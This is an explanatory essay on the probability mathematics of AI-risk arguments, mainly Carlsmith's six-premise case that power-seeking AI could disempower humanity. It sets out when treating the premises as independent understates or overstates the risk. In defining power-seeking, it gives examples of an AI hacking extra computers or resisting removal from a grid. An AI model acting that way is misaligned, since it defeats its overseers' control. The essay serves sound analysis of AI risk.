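# Does treating AI risk premises as independent understate or overstate the risk?

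## What does it mean to treat the premises of an AI risk argument as independent?

Researchers who estimate the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) often divide the path to it into steps. For example, someone builds a powerful system, the system has goals its developers never intended, and people deploy it anyway. Each step is a premise, a claim that must be true for catastrophe to happen by that path. The researchers give each premise a probability and report the product of these probabilities as the risk.

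Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises gives the probability that all of them are true only if each probability is estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. Suppose an argument has two premises, and each has a 50% chance of being true. If they are independent, both are true 25% of the time. If they are always true together, both are true 50% of the time, and if each rules out the other, they are never both true. The risk therefore differs across the three cases, even though each premise is equally likely in all of them. Someone who multiplies 50% by 50% is assuming the premises are independent, perhaps without noticing.

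### Marginal and conditional probability

The marginal probability of a premise B, written P(B), is its probability with nothing assumed about the other premises. Its conditional probability, written P(B|A), is its probability given that the earlier premises, A, are true. For example, if a commuter train runs late on 10% of all days and on half of the days when it snows, its marginal probability of lateness is 10% and its conditional probability of lateness given snow is 50%.

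Two events are independent when learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other, so that P(B|A) = P(B). A coin landing heads and a train running late are independent. Under positive dependence, the truth of one claim makes another more likely. If one colleague is late for work, a second who takes the same train is probably late too. Under negative dependence, the truth of one claim makes another less likely. If two sisters share one car and the first is out driving it, the second is less likely to be on the road. Two events can be dependent without one causing the other. The two colleagues, for example, might both be late because snow delayed their train.

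The rule for combining premises is the chain rule. For three premises it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

P(B|A) is the share of cases in which A holds where B holds too, so P(A) × P(B|A) is the probability that both hold. Multiplying this by P(C|A and B), the share of cases in which A and B both hold where C holds too, gives the probability that all three hold. This reasoning doesn't assume anything about how A, B and C are related, so the rule is exact whether or not they are independent.

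Treating the premises as independent means multiplying their marginal probabilities, P(A) × P(B) × P(C). This product matches the chain rule if the premises are independent and generally differs from it otherwise.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, made a much-discussed argument of this form in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely AI systems are to permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

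Carlsmith used "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money, computing resources, influence and continued existence. Misaligned power-seeking is an AI system's active effort to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. His example is a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies only town A when its designers wanted it to supply towns A and B. This behavior is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but it is not power-seeking. It would become power-seeking if the system hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid.

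Carlsmith expects power-seeking because power is useful for almost any objective, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of this idea fail to establish a version as strong as the argument needs.

The argument concerns only systems with three properties, which Carlsmith abbreviates as APS:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
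- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people and the real world.

AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans in this sense, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

The table gives the six premises in plain words, with Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities. The last column shows how many of 1,000 imagined futures are left after each premise, calculated with the chain rule.

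| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Futures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 650 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
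| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in such ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 135 |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 54 |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 51 |

Fifty-one futures in 1,000 is the "~5%" that Carlsmith reported. Each percentage is a share of the futures in the row above it. The 40% for premise 3 is a share of the 520 futures in which people can build APS systems and have strong reasons to, and is not an estimate for the other 480.

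Carlsmith was unsure of the result. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, from March 2022, he said he had become more worried, especially about premises 2 to 5, and a note he added to the report in May 2022 puts the overall estimate above 10%. He did not publish new numbers for the separate premises, but moderate increases would have been enough. Raising premises 2 to 5 from 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 95%, 47%, 77% and 47% brings the overall product to about 10%.

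### How independence gets into conditional numbers

Carlsmith marked each of his premises as conditional on those before it, so he did not assume that they are independent. In the 2022 talk, he said this conditioning is why multiplying their probabilities is legitimate. Most others who have made step-by-step estimates also describe their numbers as conditional.

Strict independence is impossible for some of these premises. Premise 5 is about the power-seeking described in premise 4, so it cannot be true unless premise 4 is. Neither can be true if nobody is able to build APS systems. Using a strict marginal probability for every premise would make little sense, and probably nobody does this.

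To estimate a conditional probability, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which the earlier premises came true, work out what else would be different about that world, and only then judge the next premise. Writing "given the earlier premises" next to a number is not enough. Forecasters can easily under-condition, which means giving a number as conditional without moving it far enough from the marginal probability. If they don't move it at all, they end up multiplying the probabilities as if the premises were independent.

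The probability of premise 4 depends on whether premises 2 and 3 are true. Suppose a forecaster assumes only that APS systems are feasible, and gives a 30% chance that some of them will seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage. (The 30% is invented, since Carlsmith published no figure for this case.) Now suppose the forecaster also assumes premises 2 and 3. There is strong pressure to build these systems, and ones that stay within their designers' intentions are much harder to build than ones that don't but are still tempting to use. The forecaster's probability should then be considerably higher. Carlsmith wrote that once he assumed premises 2 and 3, the probability of premise 4 "goes up a lot", and he put it at 65%.

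A less thorough forecaster might keep picturing the familiar world, in which safety problems mostly get fixed before release, and raise the estimate only from 30% to 45%. With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, the final product is then 3.6% instead of 5.1%. A forecaster who stays at 30% gets 2.4%. All three forecasters multiply correctly, and all three meant their number to be conditional.

Readers usually can't detect this, because authors seldom publish the probability they would have given without the condition. Carlsmith did so once, in a footnote to a shorter version of his argument. He gave premise 3 a probability of 40% when he assumed premises 1 and 2, but 35% when he assumed premise 1 alone. He reasoned that without strong incentives to build APS systems, a misaligned one is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy.

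The two figures also imply how likely premise 3 is without strong incentives. Carlsmith gave strong incentives an 80% chance, so the 35% must be a weighted average of 40% with them and some unknown *x* without them. Solving 0.35 = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × *x* gives *x* = 15%. So on Carlsmith's numbers premise 3 is more than twice as likely with strong incentives as without them, which is clear positive dependence. Yet using 35% in place of 40% would have lowered the final estimate only from 5.1% to 4.5%, because strong incentives were already likely. The adjustment matters more when the earlier premises are unlikely.

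People may also find it hardest to adjust to surprising premises. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination. According to Arbital, Silver knew he needed conditional probabilities, but he judged the late stages with his original picture of Trump in mind instead of imagining what he would believe about Trump and the electorate after four victories.

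This is one case, and it is memorable because the forecast looked so bad afterwards. The comparison with the markets is also somewhat unfair to Silver, because traders in March knew how Trump had won and against whom, not just that he had passed four stages. Still, the example suggests a useful test. If the probabilities given to later premises are properly conditional, learning only that the earlier premises came true should not change those probabilities.

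In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith described a related lag in his own thinking. He had agreed with a friend's remark that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations. Some months later, researchers published a paper in which 25 artificial agents lived in a simulated town, and he felt his gut shift towards the view that he himself lives in a simulation, although he would have given a very high probability to seeing something of the sort. If people can fully expect an event and still not adjust their beliefs until it happens, they will probably also adjust too little for events they merely suppose for the sake of argument. This is an extrapolation from the essay, which is about foreseeable evidence and does not test how well anyone estimates a chain of conditional probabilities.

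Carlsmith warned in 2021 that it can be hard to imagine updating on the earlier premises, and that the premises "may get treated as less correlated than they are". As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises: APS systems are feasible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones (35%), and the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is about 5%, as with the original six premises. This is weak reassurance, because Carlsmith deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions. He also doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

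Two other faults make step-by-step estimates too low, even if every probability is correctly conditioned on the earlier premises. People are reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the product. A catastrophe can also happen without one of the premises being true. For example, systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power, or someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such routes.

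Under-conditioning, by contrast, can make an estimate too high or too low. In the example of premises 3 and 4, it made the result too low because the earlier premises raised the probability of the later one. But some earlier premises may lower the probability of a later one. A trillion dollars of damage from misaligned systems might frighten governments into restricting them, which would make full disempowerment less likely. A forecaster who overlooks that reaction will give premise 5 too high a probability.

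## When does assuming independence make the estimate too low, and when too high?

With two premises, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives an estimate that is too low if the truth of one makes the other more likely, and too high if it makes the other less likely. With three or more, dependence among some premises can push the estimate down while dependence among others pushes it up. With any number of premises, the estimate can't be too high if every factor that influences them pushes them all in the same direction.

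### Two premises

The error from assuming independence is the true probability that both premises hold minus the product of their separate probabilities, or P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B). This is the covariance of the two events. Let X be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false, and define Y the same way for B. The average of X across possible futures, weighted by their probability, is P(A), and the average of Y is P(B). XY is 1 only when both premises are true, so its average is P(A and B). The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus the product of their separate averages, which is P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B).

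By the chain rule, P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B|A), so:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(A) × [P(B|A) − P(B)]

The error therefore has the same sign as P(B|A) − P(B). The order of the premises doesn't matter, because if A doubles the probability of B, then B also doubles the probability of A.

Two premises can be positively dependent even when neither causes the other. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, without seeking power against their wishes. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Premises A and B each have an 80% chance of being true if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy, and they are independent within each case. Each premise then has a 50% probability overall, so treating them as independent gives a 25% probability that both are true. But both are true 64% of the time if alignment is hard and 4% of the time if it is easy,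 which averages to 34%. Learning that A is true raises the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 80%, and this raises the probability of B from 50% to 68%.

For an example of negative dependence, let A be a serious AI accident and B be governments leaving AI companies alone. Suppose A has a 50% chance, and B has a 30% chance if A happens and a 70% chance if it doesn't. B's overall probability is again 50%, so assuming independence again gives a 25% chance of both. The true probability of both is 50% × 30%, or 15%.

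The table shows how 100 futures divide up in each case. In every row, A is true in 50 futures and so is B.

| | Both true | Only A true | Only B true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent premises | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Two world types | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 |
| A makes B less likely | 15 | 35 | 35 | 15 |

The error also equals P(both) × P(neither) − P(only A) × P(only B). For the two world types this is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09, the gap between 34% and 25%. So a forecaster can find the direction of the error by comparing the futures in which the premises are both true or both false with those in which exactly one is true.

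### Longer chains

For three premises, dividing the chain rule by the independent product gives:

P(A and B and C) / [P(A) × P(B) × P(C)] = [P(B|A) / P(B)] × [P(C|A and B) / P(C)]

Each further premise adds one more ratio of the same form, which is its probability given all the earlier premises divided by its marginal probability. Assuming independence makes the estimate too low if the product of all the ratios is above 1, and too high if it is below 1. Ratios above 1 can therefore offset ratios below 1.

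The formula also covers under-conditioning. If we replace each marginal probability with the number the forecaster actually used, the formula gives how far the forecaster's product is from the true one.

Checking the premises two at a time is not enough to tell whether assuming independence makes the estimate too low or too high. Suppose there are five equally likely futures. In two of them, A, B and C are all false. In the other three, exactly two premises are true: A and B, A and C, or B and C. Each premise has a 40% chance of being true, and each pair has a 20% chance of being true together. That is more than 40% × 40% = 16%, so every pair is positively dependent. But all three premises are never true together, so the 6.4% estimate from assuming independence is too high.

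### When the product can only be too low

A stronger kind of positive dependence, called association, rules out cases like that one. *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) defined it to study how reliable a system is when its parts do not perform independently. A set of variables is associated if any two quantities that depend on the variables, and never fall when one of the variables rises, have a covariance of zero or more.

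They then proved three facts about such variables:

- Independent variables are associated.
- If some quantities depend on associated variables and never fall when one of those variables rises, the quantities are associated too.
- If associated variables take only the values 0 and 1, the probability that all of them are 1 is at least the product of their separate probabilities of being 1. The same is true for all of them being 0, which matters for arguments that list what must go right.

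Esary and colleagues gave proofs for variables with finitely many possible values, and *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) develops the theory more generally.

To apply this to an AI risk argument, let each premise be a variable that is 1 if the premise is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose several background factors influence the premises. The independent product is then either exact or too low if three conditions hold:

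- The factors are independent of one another.
- As any factor rises, each premise becomes more likely or stays equally likely.
- Once the level of every factor is fixed, the premises are independent.

The last condition allows luck to affect each premise, as long as the luck is separate for each one. Each premise's luck then counts as another independent factor that influences only that premise. The second condition doesn't depend on how a forecaster labels the factors. If cheap safety methods make every premise less likely, then expensive ones make every premise more likely, so the cost of safety meets the condition.

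The proof is short when there is only one factor. Let a(z) and b(z) be the probabilities of A and B when the factor is at level z. Draw two levels, z and z′, independently of each other. Whichever level is higher makes both premises at least as likely, so the two differences below never have opposite signs:

[a(z) − a(z′)] × [b(z) − b(z′)] ≥ 0

Multiplying out the left side gives a(z)b(z) + a(z′)b(z′) − a(z)b(z′) − a(z′)b(z). Over all possible draws, a(z)b(z) and a(z′)b(z′) each average to P(A and B), because the premises are independent at any given level. The terms a(z)b(z′) and a(z′)b(z) each average to P(A) × P(B), because the two levels are independent. So 2 × P(A and B) − 2 × P(A) × P(B) is at least 0, which means that P(A) × P(B) is never above the true probability, P(A and B). The same argument covers a third premise, C, with "A and B" as a single premise, because "A and B" also becomes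 more likely as the factor rises.

With several factors, the covariance is the sum of two parts: the average covariance when the first factor is held fixed, and the covariance between the two quantities' average values as the first factor changes. The one-factor argument shows that the second part can't be negative, and adding the factors one at a time shows the same for the first.

This result is closely related to the Harris inequality, which Theodore Harris published in 1960 in work on percolation, the study of how connected paths form in a random medium. If each cell of a honeycomb is independently colored black or white at random, finding a black path between one pair of cells can only make a black path between another pair more likely, because extra black cells help both. The FKG inequality, which Fortuin, Kasteleyn and Ginibre published in 1971, extends this to some cases where the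 cells are not independent.

For the engineers at Boeing, an underestimate was the safer error. Esary and colleagues used the inequality to show that a simple product never overstates the reliability of certain systems, and they noted that engineers usually want a conservative figure. When the product is the probability of a catastrophe, the same inequality means the risk may be higher than the estimate.

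Holland and Rosenbaum (1985), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models IRT*, studied models in which one hidden quantity, such as a student's ability, makes every correct answer on a test more likely. They showed that the answers remain positively dependent even among students selected by their answers to other questions. If alignment difficulty were the only thing connecting the premises of an AI risk argument, each premise that came true could therefore raise the probability of later premises but never lower it.

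With two factors, that no longer has to hold. Suppose hard alignment and fierce competition are independent, and each has a 50% chance. Let A be true if at least one of them holds, B if alignment is hard, and C if competition is fierce. Given A alone, C has a probability of two-thirds. Given A and B, it falls back to one-half, because hard alignment already makes A true. All three premises are true 25% of the time, but multiplying their marginal probabilities gives 75% × 50% × 50%, or about 19%, which understates the risk. The drop from two-thirds to one-half doesn't mean that multiplying overstates the risk, because the formula uses C's marginal probability in place of its probability given A and B, and here both are 50%.

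### What an overstatement requires

Multiplying the premises' probabilities as if they were independent can give too high an estimate only if some factor makes one premise more likely and another less likely. Forecasters can therefore look for such a factor before concluding that assuming independence has made an estimate too high.

The rule also covers premises that affect each other directly. In the example of the accident and the governments, whatever causes the accident makes A more likely and B less likely. A factor that raises a premise in some circumstances and lowers it in others can also make the product too high. If the factors are negatively dependent, a forecaster has to look at their causes. For example, A might depend only on alignment difficulty and B only on competition. If hard technical problems drive companies out of the race, difficulty raises A and indirectly lowers B.

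Finding such a factor doesn't show that the product is too high, because other factors may outweigh it. Association is also stronger than the inequality requires. *On the association and other forms of positive dependence for Feller processes* (2018) treats association as the strongest of several kinds of positive dependence, and some of the weaker kinds are enough to keep the true probability at or above the independent product.

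Joag-Dev and Proschan showed in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* that negative dependence arises in sampling without replacement, among other settings. Drawing one ace from a deck leaves fewer for the second draw, so the chance of drawing two is 0.45%, lower than the 0.59% we would get by assuming independence. The premises of an AI risk argument don't usually involve a fixed supply like this. A single background factor can't make them all negatively dependent on one another either, because if it consistently makes each of three premises either more likely or less likely, it must affect at least two of them in the same direction.

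### Three factors in the AI argument

Carlsmith's premises need a small change before the rule applies to them. Premise 5 is impossible without premise 4, so premise 4 can only make it more likely. The rest of this section therefore uses premise 5 to mean that people would fail to stop the power-seeking, which is what a forecaster has to judge. That claim has its own probability, which a disaster could raise or lower.

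**Alignment difficulty** mostly pushes the premises in the same direction. The harder alignment is, the more likely it is that misaligned systems that are tempting to deploy are much easier to build than aligned ones (premise 3), that deployed systems do great damage (premise 4), and that people can't correct the problem afterwards (premise 5). The exception is when alignment is so poor that the systems are useless. Carlsmith points out that if developers couldn't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, they would probably have trouble selling them, so few homes would end up with robots that kill cats. In such cases, greater difficulty could make deployment less likely while still making failures harder to correct, which is the mixed pattern needed for assuming independence to overstate the risk.

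**Competitive pressure** makes premises 2 through 5 more likely. It strengthens the incentive to build APS systems and makes a doubtful system more tempting to deploy. Developers who take their time over safety risk falling behind, and if they cut corners to keep up, their rivals have a reason to do the same. Competition also makes failures harder to correct, because people who spend more on safe systems, including those trying to use aligned systems to contain misaligned ones, are at a disadvantage against people who don't. Carlsmith notes that drug companies compete too, without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability prevent one. If they also prevented one in AI, competition would create less positive dependence between the premises, but that alone wouldn't make the dependence negative.

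**Visibility of failures** can create positive or negative dependence, depending on what "visibility" means. If it means how easily people can detect a misaligned system, then greater visibility lowers the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5 together, because such systems become less attractive to deploy and any that do get out are easier to stop. This is positive dependence, so multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent makes the estimate too low.

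Visibility might instead mean how early and openly misaligned systems misbehave. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to be more likely to misbehave where people will catch them, because they are worse at anticipating getting caught. A clumsy system that acted too soon might make premise 4 true but provoke restrictions that make premise 5 less likely, which would be negative dependence.

Smaller incidents have a less direct effect. A warning shot is a visible, survivable case of misaligned AI behavior that comes before any catastrophe. Carlsmith has no premise that warning shots happen, so the caution they cause doesn't by itself make two premises negatively dependent. But if alignment is hard, as premise 3 says, there will probably be more warning shots and more caution before deployment. Premise 3 can therefore make premise 4 less likely in this way, though it makes it more likely in others.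 Carlsmith gave premise 4 a 35% chance of being false partly because he expected a good number of warning shots first, but he still judged that premises 2 and 3 make it much more likely overall.

### Chains with both kinds of dependence

An argument can contain both strong positive and strong negative dependence. Take premises A and B from the example with two world types, which are true together 34% of the time instead of 25%. Add a premise C, that people fail to stop the systems, with a marginal probability of 50%. Suppose that when A and B are both true, a public backlash lowers the probability of C to 30%. The ratios are 1.36 for B and 0.6 for C, which multiply to about 0.82. All three premises are true 10.2% of the time, so the 12.5% estimate that assumes independence is too high.

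If the backlash is weaker and lowers the probability of C only to 40%, the ratio for C is 0.8 and the product of the ratios is about 1.09. All three premises are then true 13.6% of the time, so the independent product of 12.5% is too low. A and B still make C less likely, but not by enough to cancel the positive dependence between A and B. The independent product would be too high only if A and B lowered the probability of C below about 37%.

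That figure must also reflect everything else A and B imply. If both are true, alignment is probably hard, so people are less likely to stop the systems. The backlash lowers the probability of C only if it outweighs this effect.

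## How large can the error be?

In the two backlash examples, assuming independence put the estimate off by only one or two percentage points. The error can be much larger, depending on how strongly the premises depend on each other, how probable each one is and how many there are.

### The outer limits

Suppose a forecaster knows the marginal probability of every premise but nothing about how the premises depend on one another. They can't all be true more often than the least likely one is, so the smallest marginal probability is an upper limit. To find a lower limit, the forecaster can add up the probabilities that each premise is false. At least one premise is false in no more than that share of futures, so all of them are true in at least the remaining share. For n premises, this gives:

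max(0, sum of the marginal probabilities − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ smallest marginal probability

These limits are the Fréchet bounds. Nobody can narrow them without information about dependence, because the probability can reach each limit under some pattern of dependence. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) describes these patterns for two events. The probability that both happen is at its upper limit when one never happens without the other. It is at its lower limit when they never happen together, or when it is certain that at least one does.

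Carlsmith meant his six probabilities as conditional, but we can illustrate the limits by reading them as marginal. Their product is 5.1%. The probability that all six premises are true can be no higher than the smallest of the six, which is 40%. It could also be zero, because the probabilities that each premise is false add up to 215%, and 100% is enough for at least one premise to be false in every possible future. The product could therefore be nearly eight times too low, or too high by any factor. In percentage points, however, the possible understatement is larger, since the product could be 35 points too low but at most about 5 points too high.

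The limits are narrower when every premise is likely. Six premises with a 90% chance each have a product of 53%, and the true probability that all six hold must lie between 40% and 90%. Treating them as independent can therefore understate the probability by at most a factor of 1.7, or overstate it by at most a factor of 1.3. The error can be much larger when several premises are near 50%.

Real premises are unlikely to reach either limit. For Carlsmith's numbers to give 40%, premises 3 and 5 would have to be true in exactly the same futures, and the other four would have to be true in all of those futures. A more moderate pattern of dependence gives a better idea of how large the error might be.

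### More premises, larger errors

The example with two world types from the previous section has such a pattern. In that example, each premise has an 80% chance of being true if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if alignment is easy (both numbers are invented).

With three premises, the chance that all are true is 51.2% if alignment is hard and 0.8% if it is easy, which averages to 26%. Multiplying the premises' overall probabilities as if they were independent gives 12.5%. With six premises, the chances are 26.2% and almost zero, which average to 13.1%, while multiplying as if they were independent gives 1.6%.

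| Number of premises | True probability | Independent product | How many times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 25% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 26% | 12.5% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 20.6% | 6.3% | 3.3 |
| 6 | 13.1% | 1.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 5.4% | 0.1% | 55 |

The error grows because each premise that comes true is further evidence that alignment is hard. The probability that alignment is hard starts at 50% and rises to 80% after one true premise, 94% after two and 98% after three. From then on, each new premise has close to an 80% chance of being true, but the independent calculation still uses 50%, so each one increases the understatement of the joint probability by a factor of about 1.6.

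The factor of 8.4 depends on how much the premises' probabilities differ between the two types of world. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true in one type and 30% in the other, all six are true 5.9% of the time, and multiplying them as if they were independent gives a result 3.8 times too low. With 60% and 40%, the result is only 1.6 times too low. The error is also smaller when the premises are more likely to be true. If each has a 95% chance when alignment is hard and 65% when it is easy, its overall probability is 80%. All six are then true 41% of the time, while assuming independence gives 26%.

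Software engineers have studied the same problem. A company might have separate teams write programs for the same task, hoping the programs won't all fail at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, modeled how often such programs fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so even programs written independently tend to fail on the same ones. The probability that two programs both fail is the square of their average failure probability, plus the variance of the failure probability across inputs.

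World types correspond to the inputs here. Each premise has an average probability of 0.5, with a variance of 0.09 across the two types, so the probability that both premises hold is 0.5² + 0.09 = 0.34, the 34% in the first row of the table. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, note that engineers struggle to estimate the quantities they need to calculate how far a particular system falls short of independence. Forecasters have the same trouble with AI, because they can't observe a sample of worlds in which alignment turned out to be hard.

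### Updating only halfway

Few forecasters would leave every probability at 50% as the premises came true. Under-conditioning is a more realistic mistake. The next table shows what happens in the six-premise example if a forecaster moves each probability only halfway from 50% to its correct conditional value.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.6% |
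| Halfway | 50% | 59% | 63% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 5.1% |
| Correct | 50% | 68% | 76% | 79% | 80% | 80% | 13.1% |

The halfway product is still 2.6 times too low. (It matches Carlsmith's 5.1% by coincidence.) Each halfway number is within 15 percentage points of the correct one, so a reader who looked at them separately might find them all reasonable. The errors compound because they all go in the same direction.

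The halfway figure is invented, but experiments give some idea of how far people update. In a typical one, participants know that one urn holds 70% red chips and another holds 30%, and they estimate the probability that a sample came from the mostly red urn. If the sample has eight red chips and four blue ones, the correct answer is 97%. *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* (Benjamin, 2019), a review that pools results from many such studies, reports that most people's intuitive answer is roughly 70% or 80%.

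Benjamin measured how much people update on evidence, using a scale where 1 is correct and 0 means ignoring the evidence. The scale applies to odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the evidence should multiply the odds by 4, someone who scores 0.5 multiplies them by only 2, the square root of 4. When participants saw evidence piece by piece, they scored 0.35 on average across five papers, and 0.53 in the two papers where they were paid for accuracy.

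In the six-premise example, each true premise should multiply the odds that alignment is hard by 4. A forecaster who scored 0.35 would get a product of 6.8%, and one who scored 0.53 would get 9.3%. These are too low by factors of 1.9 and 1.4, so the halfway rule implies a somewhat larger error than the piece-by-piece experiments suggest. But the participants saw real chips and knew what was in the urns. Forecasters have to imagine their evidence and guess how strong it is, which may well make them update less.

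In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. People updated too little on strong signals and too much on weak ones, and the switch came at signals that are right about 64% of the time. In the example, a true premise points to the correct world type 80% of the time, so it counts as a strong signal.

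If the premises instead had chances of 55% and 45% in the two world types, forecasters might overreact. Augenblick and colleagues found that people treat very weak signals as if they were twice as strong. A forecaster who did so with six such premises would get 2.0% instead of the correct 1.8%. So where people are likely to overreact, the dependence is too weak for the overreaction to matter much.

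### One premise that goes the other way

So far, hard alignment has made every premise more likely. Suppose instead that it makes one premise less likely, for example because obvious failures make people less likely to let a dangerous system spread. Let this opposed premise have probability b if alignment is hard and 1 − b if it is easy. Its marginal probability is still 50%, so the independent product doesn't change.

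Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered a software counterpart to this case, in which teams write programs using different methods, so an input that is hard for one program may be easy for another. Such programs could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent, but Popov and Littlewood thought real programs probably don't.

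With two ordinary premises and one opposed one, the probability that all three are true is ½ × [0.64b + 0.04(1 − b)]. When b = 0.35, the errors cancel and this equals the independent product of 12.5%. When b is lower, the independent product is too high. With five ordinary premises and one opposed one, the errors cancel only when b is about 0.09.

| Premises in all, one of them opposed | Independent product | True probability if b = 0.3 | True probability if b = 0.2 | Errors cancel at |
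|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 11.0% | 8.0% | b = 0.35 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3.3% | b = 0.09 |

At b = 0.3, the independent product is slightly higher than the true probability with three premises, but only about a third of it with six. Even at b = 0.2, where the opposed premise responds to alignment difficulty as strongly as each of the others, the product with six premises is about half the true probability. The single opposed premise lowers the ratio of the true probability to the independent product once, while each added ordinary premise raises it further.

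This result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the extra premises are ordinary. If two of the six are opposed, with b = 0.2 for both, all six are true only 0.9% of the time and the independent product is 1.8 times too high. If three are opposed, it is 3.8 times too high. So a long argument doesn't by itself show that the independent product is too low. That depends on how many premises a shared cause pushes each way, and how strongly.

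The example also assumes that all the ordinary premises share one cause. If three of them depended on alignment difficulty and three on an unrelated factor of the same strength, such as competition, the probability that all six are true would be 26% × 26% = 6.8%. Treating the six premises as independent would then understate that probability by a factor of 4.3 instead of 8.4.

A third assumption is that the opposed premise depends only on the world type, not on how much has already gone wrong. If people became more cautious with every premise that came true, b would in effect fall as the chain grew longer. In a six-premise chain, b would have to fall from 50% to about 9% to cancel the other errors. People would then have to notice and act on the danger in about 91% of the worlds where alignment is hard, rather than in half of them.

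### Why the premises can't all strongly oppose one another

Positive dependence across a chain of premises can be stronger than negative dependence. Any number of premises can be all true or all false together, but they can't all be opposites of each other once there are more than two. If A is true exactly when B is false, and B is true exactly when C is false, then A is true exactly when C is. *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (2015) gives the corresponding result for continuous quantities. If two of them each move exactly opposite to a third, they must move together.

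The general limit concerns correlation, which is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If n events all have the same correlation with one another, it can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). Kadane (2014), in *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables*, gives a short proof. Rescale each event's 0-or-1 variable so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1, and call the shared correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of these variables is then:

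n + n(n − 1)ρ

The first term comes from the n separate variances, and the second from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different variables. A variance can't be negative, so ρ must be at least −1/(n − 1). This limit is −1 for two events, −0.5 for three and −0.2 for six. In the world-type example, every pair of ordinary premises has a correlation of 0.36, and that could stay the same with a hundred premises.

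*What Intraclass Covariance Structures Can Symmetric Bernoulli Random Variables Have?* (Pinelis, 2022) showed that an even number of events, each with a 50% chance, can reach the limit exactly. An odd number, n, can only get as far as −1/n, which is about −0.33 for three events.

*Extremal negative dependence and the strongly Rayleigh property* (2025) shows that every pair in a set of n events can be as negatively dependent as possible at the same time only if the events' probabilities add up to at most 1 or at least n − 1. When every pair is that dependent, no two events ever happen together in the first case, and no two ever fail to happen together in the second. Carlsmith's six probabilities add up to 3.85, which is between 1 and 5, so if they were marginal probabilities, at least one pair of his premises would have to be less negatively dependent than that pair could be on its own.

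The independent product can still be far too high. The limit restricts how strongly each pair of premises can be opposed, but weak opposition in every pair can be enough to keep all the premises from being true at once. For example, six premises with a 50% chance each reach Pinelis's limit of −0.2 if exactly three of them are true in every future and each set of three is equally likely. All six are then never true together, so the correct probability is zero, while the independent product is 1.6%.

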